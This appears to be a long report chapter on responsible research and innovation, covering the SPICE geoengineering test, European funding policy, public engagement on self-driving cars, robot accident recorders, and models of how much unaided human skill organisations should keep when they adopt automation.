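Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten developed their framework while working alongside a British research project, Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE). Its researchers investigated whether people could cool the Earth by spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight, as large volcanic eruptions do. Cressey reports in *Canceled* that the project came out of a 2010 "sandpit", a workshop in which researchers devise projects and mentors recommend which to fund. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, gave SPICE £1.6 million.

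Most of the work would happen at desks and in laboratories, but the team also planned a field test. A balloon would hold up a one-kilometre hose, and a pump would send about 150 litres of water through it into the air, enough to fill two baths. The engineers wanted to learn how the balloon and its tether moved to improve their computer models.

The water would not have affected the climate. However, the test would have been a visible step towards a technology that could change the weather in countries that had no say in it. The research councils therefore set up a decision gate. An independent panel would judge the team's response to five criteria, then advise the councils whether the test should proceed and on what conditions:

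1. The team had identified and managed the risks, and the remaining risks were acceptable.
2. The test complied with the relevant regulations.
3. The team would communicate the nature and purpose of the project clearly.
4. The team had described possible applications and effects, and had arranged to keep reviewing them.
5. The team had ways of finding out what the public and other interested groups thought.

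The panel met in 2011 and was satisfied with the team's answers on safety and regulation, but it wanted more work on the other three criteria. On its advice, the councils postponed the balloon flight, which the team had planned for that autumn. Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* reported the team's public commitment to "openness and transparency". Some environmental groups protested that the public had been consulted too little.

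A patent application then emerged during preparations for a presentation. Hugh Hunt, one of the SPICE investigators, and Peter Davidson, one of the sandpit's mentors, had filed it before anyone proposed the project. It covered a way of carrying solid particles into the stratosphere by balloon or airship. Matthew Watson, who led SPICE, said the team learned the details only a year into the project and called the application "a potentially significant conflict of interest".

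Davidson replied that he had told EPSRC he might have intellectual property, and that he had stayed out of the sandpit's discussions of SPICE. The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled* also reports that the funders knew of the potential conflict before they awarded the grant, but another mentor told Cressey he had not known about the application. Hunt said that engineers normally protect their inventions and that any income would go to a trust fund for climate charities. Neither report suggests that anyone acted improperly.

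In May 2012 the project's partners agreed to cancel the test. Watson explained the decision in a personal statement, which Stephen (2012), an emeritus professor of engineering design at the University of Edinburgh, reproduced and criticised on a mailing list. Besides the patent, Watson cited the lack of international rules for such experiments. He thought this made even a harmless demonstration "somewhat premature", though many of his colleagues disagreed. Public discussion of these issues would also take time, and delay would make the test's results less useful to the rest of the project. The climate modelling and laboratory work continued.

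Stephen thought the decision made no sense. He pointed out that a patent doesn't stop other people doing research, and that this one mentioned solid particles while SPICE planned to use a liquid. The team could also have pumped water up to the balloon without letting it out of the hose. That might have produced most of the engineering data, but would not have answered the objection that a technology demonstration was premature without rules.

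Stilgoe and colleagues concluded that their approach had materially influenced the project. Their conclusion is convincing for the postponement, because the test had passed on safety and regulation and would otherwise probably have gone ahead that autumn. It is less clear for the cancellation, because the patent contributed to it and none of the five criteria explicitly required the team to disclose who might profit from the technology, although that is one of the framework's questions about purposes.

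Stilgoe and colleagues were also judging a process they had helped to create. They acknowledged that they joined only after the project had funding and institutional approval. By then, the panel could delay a balloon test but could not decide whether Britain should fund research on cooling the planet.

Whether the cancellation was a good outcome depends on what one thinks of that research. People who expect the world to need emergency cooling will regret the loss of cheap, harmless data, while those who fear that each experiment makes large-scale use more likely will be glad of the delay. The gate could not settle who was right, but it made both sides argue before the launch instead of after it.

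### AREA, and a version for computing

EPSRC published a policy on responsible innovation in 2013, based on the AREA framework (anticipate, reflect, engage and act). These are plainer words for the four dimensions that Stilgoe and colleagues had proposed. Only the change from "inclusion" to "engage" matters, because a research team can "engage" people by inviting them to an evening event, whereas "inclusion" suggests that they have some part in the decision.

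Researchers in computing doubted that the framework suited their work. For *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* (2017), Marina Jirotka's team drew on interviews conducted between 2011 and 2013 with British computer scientists, from doctoral students to leading professors, and with funders and professional bodies. Many researchers welcomed questions that would help them think about the results of their work. They also raised problems that they thought were worse in computing than in other fields:

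- Nobody can tell what people will eventually do with a piece of basic research.
- Software can appear and spread around the world on the same day, with little or no oversight.
- So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who is accountable for its effects.
- Systems merge into one another, which makes it hard to say what any one of them is for.

*Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* links these problems to the "four Ps" of research, which are product, process, people and purpose. Product, process and purpose resemble the subjects that Stilgoe and colleagues had used, and "people" is an addition. The extended framework, AREA Plus, combines the four Ps with the four AREA activities to give researchers a set of questions, with links to further reading and methods. When anticipating effects on people, the developers of the chemical plant's data-analysis tool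 might ask which operators would get less practice. When deciding how to act on the process, they might ask who could stop a release.

Jirotka's team had a good answer to the complaint that researchers can't predict the effects of their work. Computer scientists have spent decades producing visions, promises and hype about the future, mostly without examining them. A researcher whose grant application promises to transform hospitals can't easily claim that the effects on doctors are impossible to imagine. The team asked researchers to think more carefully about the futures they were already describing, without expecting perfect foresight.

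The speed of software is a more serious difficulty, because a set of questions doesn't slow development down. A company that updates its product daily can't convene a citizens' jury for each update. It could reserve that kind of scrutiny for changes that alter people's role, such as letting an AI agent delete files without asking, and use tests for routine updates.

Owen, Pansera and colleagues (2021), in *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation*, found that by 2013 the framework was already well established within EPSRC, which funds research in British universities, but that university research communities had since adopted it only to a limited extent. The framework had to compete there with other priorities and other ideas of what researchers are responsible for. A researcher can complete the responsible innovation section of a grant application and then run the project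 as before.

### Rise and decline in European policy

European officials took up RRI at about the same time. According to *Responsible Innovation*, a case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of research, the European Commission announced in 2011 that it would reorganise European research around the idea. Owen had attended a meeting of an expert group on RRI that March. RRI then became a theme across Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding programme for 2014 to 2020.

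The idea changed as officials put it into practice. *An unfinished journey?* (Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten, 2021) traces how the original vision came to be framed around five "keys": gender, open access, science communication, ethics and public engagement. Keys are easier to administer than reflexivity, since a funder can count the women on a project or its open-access papers. But a project could publish openly, employ as many women as men and give talks in schools without anyone asking whether it was building the right thing.

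Genus and Stirling criticize EU policy in this period more broadly for treating all innovation as good in itself. Officials tended to start with a technology that established interests were already developing and then look for problems it might solve. Starting with the problem could lead to a different answer. If a chemical plant wants to use less energy, for example, the best solution may be better insulation rather than AI.

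RRI lost its special status in Horizon Europe, the programme for 2021 to 2027. Several of its elements survived under their own names, including ethics, gender equality, open science and citizen science, in which members of the public take part in research. According to the Bassetti Foundation's summary of their article, Robinson, Simone and Mazzonetto argue that the new programme's focus on missions is a chance to apply what a decade of RRI taught people about designing technology with the public.

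The arguments for the next programme, which will run from 2028 to 2034, emphasise competitiveness. In its 2025 proposal, published by the Council of the EU, the European Commission argued that Europe must prioritise research and innovation "to remain competitive, resilient, and united". A resolution by the European Parliament (2025) called for the programme to rest on high ethical standards as well as a drive for competitiveness. A 2026 text from the Council of the EU includes environmental and societal impact among the programme's aims. These aims are compatible with RRI but much less demanding, because a project can have a large impact on society without its leaders ever changing course in response to people outside it.

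### Objections and replies

Critics often complain that nobody can say exactly what responsible innovation is. In *Responsible innovation scholarship*, Fisher, Smolka and colleagues (2024) reviewed about 300 articles from the field's main journal and described the concept as "underdetermined, contested, and encompassing". Their sample of dozens of related approaches includes care ethics, open science, corporate social responsibility and "slow innovation". They defend this variety and want the journal to be a place where scholars with different approaches can argue about which are better.

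That is a reasonable policy for a journal, but a funder must be able to tell a project that it has not done enough. The SPICE gate's criteria were clear enough for a team to fall short on three of them, so people can make the idea specific when they need to. The vagueness does most harm when an organisation publicly commits to responsible innovation without saying what would breach that commitment.

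A more damaging objection is that RRI has little power over companies. A research council can withhold a grant, but a company that develops a product with its own money doesn't need one. Competition makes this worse, because a firm that pauses to consult its customers' employees may lose the market to one that doesn't. Collingridge observed that competitors can also become so committed to one vision of the future that they race to perfect the same technology and stop exploring alternatives.

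Supporters can reply that governments, like funders, can set conditions and can write them into laws and public contracts, as Britain did for self-driving cars with its Automated Vehicles Act. But in such cases the law, not RRI, compels companies. RRI may still help work out what the law should require, if legislators are willing to act on the answer.

Participation can also be a formality. Genus and Stirling report criticism that public engagement has stayed at the margins, while people with more power make the important commitments elsewhere and often earlier. Organisers who choose the participants and the question can use an engagement event to confirm what they have already decided. *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* acknowledges that people can misuse engagement in this way, and that putting RRI into practice may cause power struggles.

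Leaving decisions to experts is also risky. Genus and Stirling mention the leading 1930s authority on lead in the environment, whose findings became the basis for a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge proposed making interest groups share power by giving each a veto over decisions. A veto would give the reactor's operators influence, but they could also use it to block an improvement that threatened their jobs. Collingridge also did not explain how to decide in advance who is affected and therefore gets a veto. A more modest rule would require the company to reply in writing to each objection and to identify any decision that changed as a result. Managers could still reject the operators' objections, but would find it harder to ignore them.

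Finally, it is hard to show that RRI works. If a team anticipates a danger and avoids it, nobody can be sure that any harm would have occurred otherwise. SPICE was a single project with no comparison group, and the patent dispute makes it even harder to interpret. An expert group that drew up RRI indicators for the European Commission suggested that each field or project would ultimately have to redevelop them to fit its own circumstances, which would make projects difficult to compare.

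Some of this difficulty is avoidable. A funder with forty similar projects could randomly assign twenty to go through a decision gate like the one for SPICE. Independent reviewers could then compare how many projects in each group changed their designs, and why. The reviewers would have to return several years later, when people were using the results, to learn whether the changes did any good. For automated systems, they could then test whether the operators could still take over.

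## What has responsible innovation changed in automated systems?

RRI has had a clearer effect on how researchers study automated systems than on the systems people use. Research teams working on cars and robots have brought new people into the discussion, changed what they test and designed a recorder to help explain accidents. But two of the car projects did not address whether drivers would still be able to take over, although both dealt with cars that would prompt them to.

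### Asking people about self-driving cars

Cohen, Stilgoe and Cavoli (2018), in *Reframing the governance of automotive automation*, report on British workshops for people with a stake in self-driving cars, which they describe as the country's first systematic process of this kind. They presented the results as questions for the debate about governing these cars, and concluded that the debate urgently needed to broaden. In their view, testing cars on open roads can teach governments only part of what they need to know. For example, a road test can show how often a car asks its driver to take over, but not how well the driver will respond after five years of rarely driving. Such questions can change what officials investigate, but they don't oblige a manufacturer to change a car.

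The government also consulted the public about automated vehicles. McCool (2019) reported on one of these consultations for the Department for Transport in *CAV public acceptability dialogue*, with contributions from Cohen and Stilgoe.

*Rejecting acceptance*, an analysis of two large public dialogues on self-driving vehicles, criticises the assumption that people who hear more about the technology will accept it and then use it. Policymakers who assume this see members of the public as future users instead of citizens, and take for granted that everyone knows what the technology will be. The paper concludes that dialogue can shift established ideas about a technology, but only if policymakers are open to changing their own. By that standard, a dialogue isn't responsive if officials can only learn from it how to win people over, however many people attend.

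A more recent government study, *Public perceptions on safety automated vehicles*, used deliberative workshops, in which people discuss a subject at length before giving their views. The study concerns the statement of safety principles under the Automated Vehicles Act, which will help decide which cars may drive themselves. Workshops tied to a legal document are more likely to change something than a general consultation, provided officials haven't already decided what the document will say.

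For *Trust in autonomous vehicles*, Raats, Lund and Brodersen (2024) asked 22 people from the outskirts of Gothenburg, Sweden, how they might share self-driving pods with friends and neighbours. In seven online workshops, the participants marked on a map where a pod could collect them and which roads would be difficult for it. Their trust in the pods depended at least as much on their relationships with one another as on the technology. This finding is useful for planning a shared service, and a laboratory test of a single passenger would probably not have revealed it.

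### From values to design requirements

In *Organizing a Collaborative Development of Technological Design Requirements Using a Constructive Dialogue*, Flipse and Puylaert (2017) tried to turn people's values into requirements for engineers. Their example was a car whose driver can read a newspaper but must take the wheel when asked.

The researchers first interviewed one representative each from government, manufacturers, likely buyers and other road users, along with two experts from the Dutch motoring association. Interviewees designed a brochure for their ideal self-driving car. Three more experts sorted most of the resulting 72 statements into seven values, and the researchers added an eighth, security, from the literature. Next, 144 people each divided 80 points among the eight values. Buyers, other road users and officials ranked safety first, while manufacturers ranked it lower. However,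 only seven people from manufacturers responded, and they disagreed widely.

Finally, the researchers held workshops to translate the values into norms, and the norms into requirements. One group turned safety into "fewer accidents", and then into a requirement that automated vehicles cause 95 percent fewer accidents than current cars. Engineering students and graduates stood in for the four groups because Flipse and Puylaert couldn't find real representatives who were willing and able to come.

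The eight values did not include drivers keeping their ability to drive. One value, "spending time differently", meant being free to do something else in the car, which would make drivers less ready to take over. The method may partly explain the omission, since people designing a brochure for an ideal car are unlikely to mention that drivers could lose their skills.

The method could deal with the problem if somebody raised it. Suppose a participant proposed "staying fit to take over" as a ninth value. The norm might be that drivers can take over as well after a year of using the system as they could at first. The requirement might be that the car regularly prompts its driver to drive for a while on quiet roads. This would conflict with "spending time differently", and the participants would have to discuss how much free time drivers should give up.

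Flipse and Puylaert say that they were demonstrating a method, not seeking valid results about cars, and that its effect on real engineering still needs to be confirmed. Students can show that the exercise works as a conversation, but a manufacturer's representative would have to defend the requirement to colleagues working to a budget and a launch date.

### Horses, near misses and missing drivers

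*Responsible innovation; responsible data. A case study in autonomous driving* (Ten Holter, Kunze and colleagues, 2022) describes the RoAD project, which examined what data self-driving cars record and whether investigators could use it after a crash. The team, mostly from Oxford, planned the work around the four AREA activities and interviewed about 20 people, including insurers, lawyers, engineers, a former air accident investigator and representatives of cyclists and pedestrians.

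The case study gives unusually specific examples of what changed during the project. After a public event, the team realised that it had left out horse riders, although there was little research on how horses and self-driving cars might affect each other. The team added them, and later a police vehicle specialist, the Law Commission of England and Wales, and a car manufacturer. The manufacturer's demonstration showed that the data its cars recorded fell far short of what an accident investigator would need.

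The interviews also changed the project's simulator tests. The team had planned to simulate a self-driving car hitting a lone pedestrian with no witnesses. It learned from the interviews that many policies and studies neglect near misses, so it added a scenario in which the car almost hits something.

Near misses are important for studying takeovers because an increase in late responses could warn a manufacturer, before anyone dies, that drivers are paying less attention. But Ten Holter and colleagues don't discuss drivers' skill, which matters because their project covered cars that can ask a driver to take over as well as cars that never need one. Their list of interviewees includes nobody who represents ordinary drivers, though the team also planned a survey of the public.

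Ten Holter and colleagues conclude that engagement led to substantively different outcomes. Their conclusion is convincing for the added interviews and the near-miss scenario, because they can say what prompted each change. It is harder to tell whether the changes made the project more successful, because neither the funder nor the team had chosen a measure of success. Ten Holter and colleagues recommend that funders who require responsible innovation also assess it.

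Any effect on actual cars would have to come through regulation or manufacturers. The team gave its findings to the Law Commission, which was then working on the rules for self-driving vehicles, but the case study doesn't establish what difference the findings made.

### A flight recorder for robots

RoAD grew out of an idea that its co-author Marina Jirotka had developed with the roboticist Alan Winfield. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, argue that people trust airliners partly because crash investigations are public. They want robots to carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder.

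*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for a recorder that saves a robot's sensor readings, its decisions and ideally the reasons for them, the commands sent to its motors, and the positions the motors actually reached. Investigators can compare the commands with the positions to tell whether the software sent a wrong command or the motors failed to carry out a correct one.

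Each record includes the date, the time and a checksum, which is a number calculated from the record's contents that helps reveal corrupted data. Information flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. When the memory is full, each new record replaces the oldest one.

This design suits sudden accidents better than slow ones. If a recorder on the reactor with the clogged heat exchanger held only the last day of data, it would show an open valve and a rising temperature. It would have overwritten the weeks in which the valve gradually opened. An engineer can avoid this by storing a daily summary for much longer, but will only think to do so if they anticipate slow failures.

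The draft also lets the manufacturer decide much of what a robot records. In the records of the robot's operation, the clock time and checksum are compulsory, but the fields for sensors, motors and decisions are optional. This flexibility is understandable because robots differ, but a manufacturer could comply with the draft and still leave an investigator without the data that would explain an accident.

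### Testing the recorder with staged accidents

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) set out a plan to test such recorders by staging accidents with real robots and with volunteers playing the victims, witnesses and investigators. The plan was part of RoboTIPS, a five-year research programme funded by EPSRC.

In July 2022, five volunteers acted out an accident with a care robot in Bristol. One expert in accident investigation and one in robot safety inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and read the robot's logs. RoboTIPS reports that they correctly worked out what the robot had done. A year later in Oxford, investigators used testimony and recorder data to find out why a child's robot dog had started to misbehave. In the scenario, the cause was a software virus.

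In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) describe a third test in more detail. A volunteer played Paul, a warehouse worker wearing a powered suit that helps him lift boxes. Paul scuffled with his supervisor, Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Paul then ignored advice to take a break and went back to lifting without waiting for another supervisor. A box fell on his face and knocked him out.

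Paul told the investigators that the suit had stopped responding. His manager thought he had been upset and had made the wrong movement. Every value in the recorder's log had dropped to zero when Paul fell, which supported his account, and the organisers had cut the power. The investigators recommended a fail-safe to keep the suit from freezing under load if it lost power.

The manager's account could easily have made Paul a moral crumple zone. He had broken the safety rules by working alone, so he was easy to blame, and without the log it would have been his word against his manager's. A recorder that shows what a machine did can protect someone from blame for a failure they could not have prevented.

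The recorder was less helpful about the scuffle. It showed no movement of the suit's arms, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike. But data from the suit's muscle sensors was missing because of an unplanned fault that day, so the investigators could not be confident.

They also found the logs hard to interpret and asked for software that could plot or replay them. Winfield and colleagues call the evidence of the power cut unambiguous but acknowledge that a log full of zeros could mean a broken recorder. They suggest adding a regular signal to confirm that the robot is on and working.

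These exercises show that investigators can use the recorder, but not how much it improves an investigation. The project team wrote the scenarios and caused the failures. The lead investigator in the exoskeleton test had co-written the project's earlier work on investigating robot accidents. A better experiment would give the same staged accident to several independent teams, let only half of them see the logs, and count how many found the cause.

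### Why a recorder doesn't keep anyone in practice

The recorder is passive by design. It gives the operator nothing to do during a quiet shift, and an investigation begins only after something goes wrong or nearly does. After the reactor overheats, the log might show that an alarm sounded and that the operator turned the valve too far, but not whether the operator misunderstood the situation or had forgotten how far to turn it.

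An accident investigation can lead to better training, as it often has in aviation. The data investigators use could also show who lacks practice before an accident happens. Modern aircraft recorders log autopilot settings, so an airline could count how often each pilot flies by hand, which US regulators were not well placed to determine. A plant could track how many months have passed since each operator last controlled the valve. The company would then have to schedule practice for the people who needed it.

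The ethical black box is still a proposal, though it has working prototypes, and the draft standard doesn't require anyone to install one. Winfield and Jirotka also describe a change already in effect, the 2016 British standard BS 8611, which helps designers identify the ethical hazards of robots. Their examples of social hazards include deception, addiction and unemployment, but not the loss of skill among people who keep their jobs.

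Most standards are voluntary, but governments can make them compulsory or require them in public contracts. In 2018 Winfield and Jirotka counted ten sets of principles for robots and AI, seven of them published in the previous year, and found little evidence that principles had changed practice. They suggested being sceptical of a company's ethical claims unless it publishes evidence, such as who sits on its ethics board and what powers the board has.

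### What happens after the purchase

People lose skill by using an automated system for months or years, usually after the research project that produced it has ended. The organisation that bought the system decides who supervises it and how often they practise, and research funders have little influence over these decisions.

Gomez-Beldarrain, Alfrink and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations*, studied how one buyer of automated systems makes decisions. They interviewed nine members of the innovation department at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, which wants the restricted area where aircraft move to run autonomously by 2050. The department looks for suppliers and tests products such as self-driving buses, baggage robots and autonomous wheelchairs at the airport. Other departments then put the successful ones into service.

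The staff usually tested the technology first and wrote a "concept of operation", a plan of who will do what, including when something goes wrong, only after the technology worked. One explained that planning the work in detail with many experts would be a waste if the technology turned out to be unsuitable. This sensibly saves effort on projects that fail, but when a project succeeds, the airport has usually chosen the type of system before anyone considers how workers will use it. Some staff thought this was too late and wanted the operations department involved earlier.

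They also disagreed about whether people would need to take over. The airport had trained 26 employees to use the autonomous wheelchair and reset it after a malfunction. But another member of the department thought a fallback might be necessary only if the technology was not "proven enough". Bainbridge's argument implies that reliable technology can leave people less prepared to take over. In a trial at Schiphol, a bus ran for ten months with few problems. If such a bus still needs help occasionally, the people who provide it will have had very little practice.

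Trials at the airport revealed problems that nobody had foreseen. One baggage vehicle could drive in snow but stopped at the snow piled beside the road, which a human driver would have passed. The airport learned that it would have to clear its roads more widely. Workers act as safety operators during these trials, so the airport could also study how they take over from the vehicles. It could measure how quickly they respond in the first week and again after several uneventful months, before it decides how many people to keep and how to train them.

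Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues suggest several changes to how organisations buy and manage automation:

- Ground workers should help to compare suppliers, while the airport can still choose a different system.
- The contract should give the airport the right to reconfigure the system after it is in use.
- Plans should include what people will do when the automation fails.
- After a breakdown, managers and workers should review the arrangement together before restarting it.

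The right to reconfigure is the most important of these for maintaining skill, because the airport may not notice a decline for years. If baggage drivers get worse at taking over, the airport might want them to drive one trip in ten themselves. Unless the contract includes this right, the airport may have to pay whatever the supplier asks for that change, which is the kind of control cost that Collingridge warned about.

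The suggestions are plausible but untested. The study covers nine people at one airport and includes no interviews with the workers who would be affected, as its authors acknowledge. The lead researcher spends one or two days a week in the department, which gave her good access but may have made her colleagues less frank. Nobody measured skill, so the study explains how an organisation can neglect skill but can't show how much anyone has lost.

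Involving workers early can also harm them. Raats and colleagues cite research in rural India that proposed including farmers' traditional practical knowledge when developing technology. A company building a weeding robot might ask farmers how they recognise a sick plant, and build a much better robot as a result. The robot might also make that knowledge unnecessary on the farm, so that the next generation never learns it. Engineers at the chemical plant used the operators' tinkering in much the same way.

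### An illustration: buying an AI aid for colonoscopy

A hypothetical hospital performs 4,000 colonoscopies a year and wants to buy software that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The four dimensions of RRI would require it to do some work before signing the contract.

For anticipation, the hospital would describe what could happen over several years. Detection without the software might fall, as it did at the four Polish centres, although the cause there is disputed. A cyberattack could disable the software for a week. Trainees might never learn to search the bowel without it, and doctors might search less thoroughly for the flat growths that the software is worse at finding. The hospital would write down which of these it expects so that it could later check its predictions.

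For reflexivity, the managers would state why they want the software. If they hope to find more growths, the length of an examination should stay the same. If they also hope to fit in more patients, doctors may hurry and find fewer growths, and the software could be wrongly blamed in a later test. The managers would also have to examine their assumption that a doctor will catch whatever the software misses.

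To practise inclusion, the hospital would consult experienced doctors, trainees, nurses and patients while it could still reject the software or buy a different product. Trainees might ask to perform their first examinations without the software. Doctors would probably want a promise that managers won't use the results of skill tests to punish them. The hospital would reply to each request in writing and explain any refusal.

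Responsiveness requires a way to discover a problem and the power to act on it. As a baseline, the hospital would first record how often its doctors find at least one adenoma during an examination in the three months before installation. It would also record each patient's age, the reason for the examination, and how long the doctor spent inspecting the bowel, because gaps in such data made the Polish result hard to interpret.

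After installation, the hospital would switch the software off for a randomly chosen quarter of examinations, which would provide another 1,000 unaided colonoscopies in the first year. It would also ask a similar hospital without the software for its figures from the same periods. If detection fell at both hospitals, the software would be a less likely cause.

Suppose the hospital agrees to act if unaided detection falls by at least 4 percentage points from a baseline of 30 percent. Chance alone can produce such a fall. If doctors find adenomas in a proportion *p*₁ of *n* examinations before installation and *p*₂ of *n* afterwards, the standard error of the difference is √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n*]. The table uses this formula to show how often the rule would give the right answer, assuming the patients in the two periods are comparable.

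| Unaided examinations in each period | Chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed | Chance of noticing a true fall of 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 63% |
| 250 | 16% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 84% |

A single doctor might perform only 100 unaided examinations in each period, so the rule would be a poor way to judge individuals. It works much better for the whole department, though it would still miss a true six-point fall about one time in six. Several hospitals could pool their results to detect such falls more reliably.

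The test also has a drawback for patients. The trials and the US study of veterans' facilities suggest that if the software were used on the 1,000 patients examined without it, doctors might find adenomas in 50 to 80 more of them. The hospital could miss fewer of these adenomas by running the software silently and showing its marks only after the doctor has inspected each stretch of bowel. But doctors who know the marks are coming might search less carefully, so this would be a less realistic test of how they work alone. The software would also need a silent mode, which the hospital should ask for before buying it.

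Finally, the hospital would agree in advance what to do if unaided detection fell by 4 points. A named senior doctor would first check whether the patients or the inspection times had changed. If neither explained the fall, the hospital would schedule more practice without the software and repeat the test. If detection still didn't recover, the senior doctor could restrict the software's use without a penalty under the contract. The hospital would also compare results with the software on, since restricting the software could harm patients if it still helped find more growths overall. If unaided detection held steady for several years, the hospital could switch the software off less often.

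## How much unaided skill should an organisation keep?

The hypothetical hospital agreed to act if its doctors' unaided detection fell by 4 percentage points, but that threshold was arbitrary. To choose a better one, the hospital would have to decide how many growths its doctors must find when the software is down, and how long they might have to work without it. Gan and Gan published a mathematical model in September 2026 that converts decisions like these into an amount of skill.

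Their main example is a company that maintains an important software service. Its staff use an automated checker to help review every code change. Then the checker becomes unavailable, or the code changes in a way it can't analyse, and the staff have to find the errors themselves.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

The hit rate is the share of faulty changes that a reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes that the reviewer flags. A test has to record both, because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate.

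The sensitivity index *d′* from vigilance research combines the two rates. Here it measures how much more suspicious faulty changes look than sound ones on average, in standard deviations. If the reviewer's impressions follow bell curves of equal width, then

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below 0, so *z*(0.5) is 0. Five percent lies below −1.645, so *z*(0.05) is −1.645. A reviewer who catches half of all errors with a 5 percent false-alarm rate therefore has a *d′* of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645.

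When sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their *d′* values add. If a person has a *d′* of 1.5 and a checker has a *d′* of 2, the squares sum to 2.25 + 4 = 6.25, so together they have a *d′* of 2.5. Gan and Gan therefore measure skill in units of *d′*². In their example, people with no training in the task start with 0.25 units, and practice and training add more.

### Why a better checker makes practice less worthwhile

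The table below applies this formula to reviewers with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The skilled reviewers have 2.46 units more than the untrained ones, which is enough to catch half the errors without a checker.

| Checker | Untrained reviewers catch | Skilled reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 50% |
| Weak (*d′*² of 2.25) | 47% | 72% |
| Medium (*d′*² of 6.25) | 82% | 91% |
| Strong (*d′*² of 16) | 99.1% | 99.6% |

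The same skill adds 37 percentage points without a checker but only about half a point with the strong checker. Practice is also expensive, because people do the work more slowly than the software. A company that weighs the cost of practice against the errors it prevents will therefore pay for less practice when its checker is better.

Gan and Gan simulated three companies that differed only in their checkers. Each company expected skill to fade, bore the full cost of missed errors, and chose the practice and training that minimised its total costs. Skill faded by 15 percent per period, and the checkers were unavailable 20 percent of the time. The next table shows what happened when a checker failed after working for a long time.

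| Checker | Units of skill kept | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model with made-up parameters, not from real companies. They do show that skill can decline without complacency. The company with the strong checker kept some training but no routine practice, because that was the cheapest policy even after it counted all the harm.

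Although the company with the better checker missed many more errors during outages than the company with the weak checker (41.3 against 23.0 percent), it missed fewer overall in a long simulation (8.8 against 15.0 percent). The model therefore does not support refusing a better checker.

The quick recovery depends on the assumption that new training starts to help in the next period. Endoscopists, for example, take years to train, so the hospital could not rebuild their skill that quickly after the software failed.

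The central mechanism also doesn't apply to every task. Some tools make expertise more valuable, such as a scanner whose images only a trained doctor can interpret. Even in Gan and Gan's model, a better checker can raise the value of skill if the company tolerates very few false alarms and would catch less than half of the errors. Gan and Gan acknowledge that no existing study, including the Polish colonoscopy study, isolates the mechanism.

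### The price of a minimum standard

A company that minimises its average costs gives little weight to rare outages. To be protected whenever an outage occurs, it has to set a separate minimum standard for skill. Gan and Gan calculated the cost of always keeping enough skill to catch at least half of the errors without the checker.

Companies with the weak and medium checkers already kept enough skill, so the minimum standard added nothing to their costs. With the strong checker, it raised costs by about 15 percent, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period in the model's arbitrary units. That was still far less than the 1.203 with the medium checker or the 1.835 with the weak one. In this example, a company that wants to meet the minimum standard does best to buy the strong checker and spend some of the savings on practice.

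Companies have less reason to keep unaided skill if other people bear most of the harm. When the company with the medium checker bore only 30 percent of the harm, it kept 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46 and caught 23 percent of errors at the start of an outage instead of 50 percent. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would correct that incentive, but it would not guarantee any particular level of skill during an outage, because the company with the strong checker already paid for all the harm it caused and still caught only about one error in five.

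### Working back from a target

Suppose the company requires its reviewers to catch 90 percent of errors without the checker, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. That false-alarm rate requires a threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the average sound change. To catch 90 percent of errors, the average faulty change must be another 1.282 standard deviations above the threshold. The required *d′* is the sum of these two distances, which is 2.926 when calculated from the unrounded values.

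The square of 2.926 is 8.56. Untrained people already supply 0.25, so practice and training have to supply the other 8.31 units, about 3.4 times as much skill as the company with the medium checker kept. Catching 99 percent of errors, an ambitious target, would take 15.5 units.

The company also needs a buffer, because skill can keep fading until new training takes effect. Gan and Gan give an example in which skill fades by 10 percent per period and training takes four periods to help. A team that starts with 1 unit of skill has 0.729 units after three periods, when it makes its last decision before the training takes effect. To have 1 unit left at that point, it has to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372 units.

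Combining the two calculations gives a starting requirement of 8.31 × 1.372, or about 11.4 units. A team with that much skill would catch 96 percent of errors on the first day of the outage and 90 percent three periods later. A team that started with only 8.31 units would catch 81 percent by then.

The buffer grows quickly with the training delay. If training took twelve periods, the company would need to start with 3.19 units for each unit required. It would need less if the outage ended sooner, if trainees were already due to qualify, or if checking by hand during the outage kept the reviewers in practice. The last exception could be important, because reviewers would spend the outage doing the work they had been missing.

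The percentage of time a checker is available is a poor guide to how large the reserve should be. A checker that is down every fifth day and one that is down for ten weeks in a row each year are both available about 80 percent of the time. With the first, the company can often hold a difficult change until the next day, but with the second it needs people who can manage without it for ten weeks.

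### Can a company measure its reserve?

The 10 and 15 percent loss rates are hypothetical, so a company would have to measure its own. It could plant known errors in otherwise sound work and test reviewers with and without the checker. According to Gan and Gan, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures *d′* with a standard error of about 0.25. This is precise enough to show that a team with a *d′* of 1.65 falls well short of 2.93, but not to detect a single period's fading, which would lower that team's *d′* only to about 1.53. To estimate the loss rate, the company would have to wait longer between tests, use more cases or pool the results of many reviewers.

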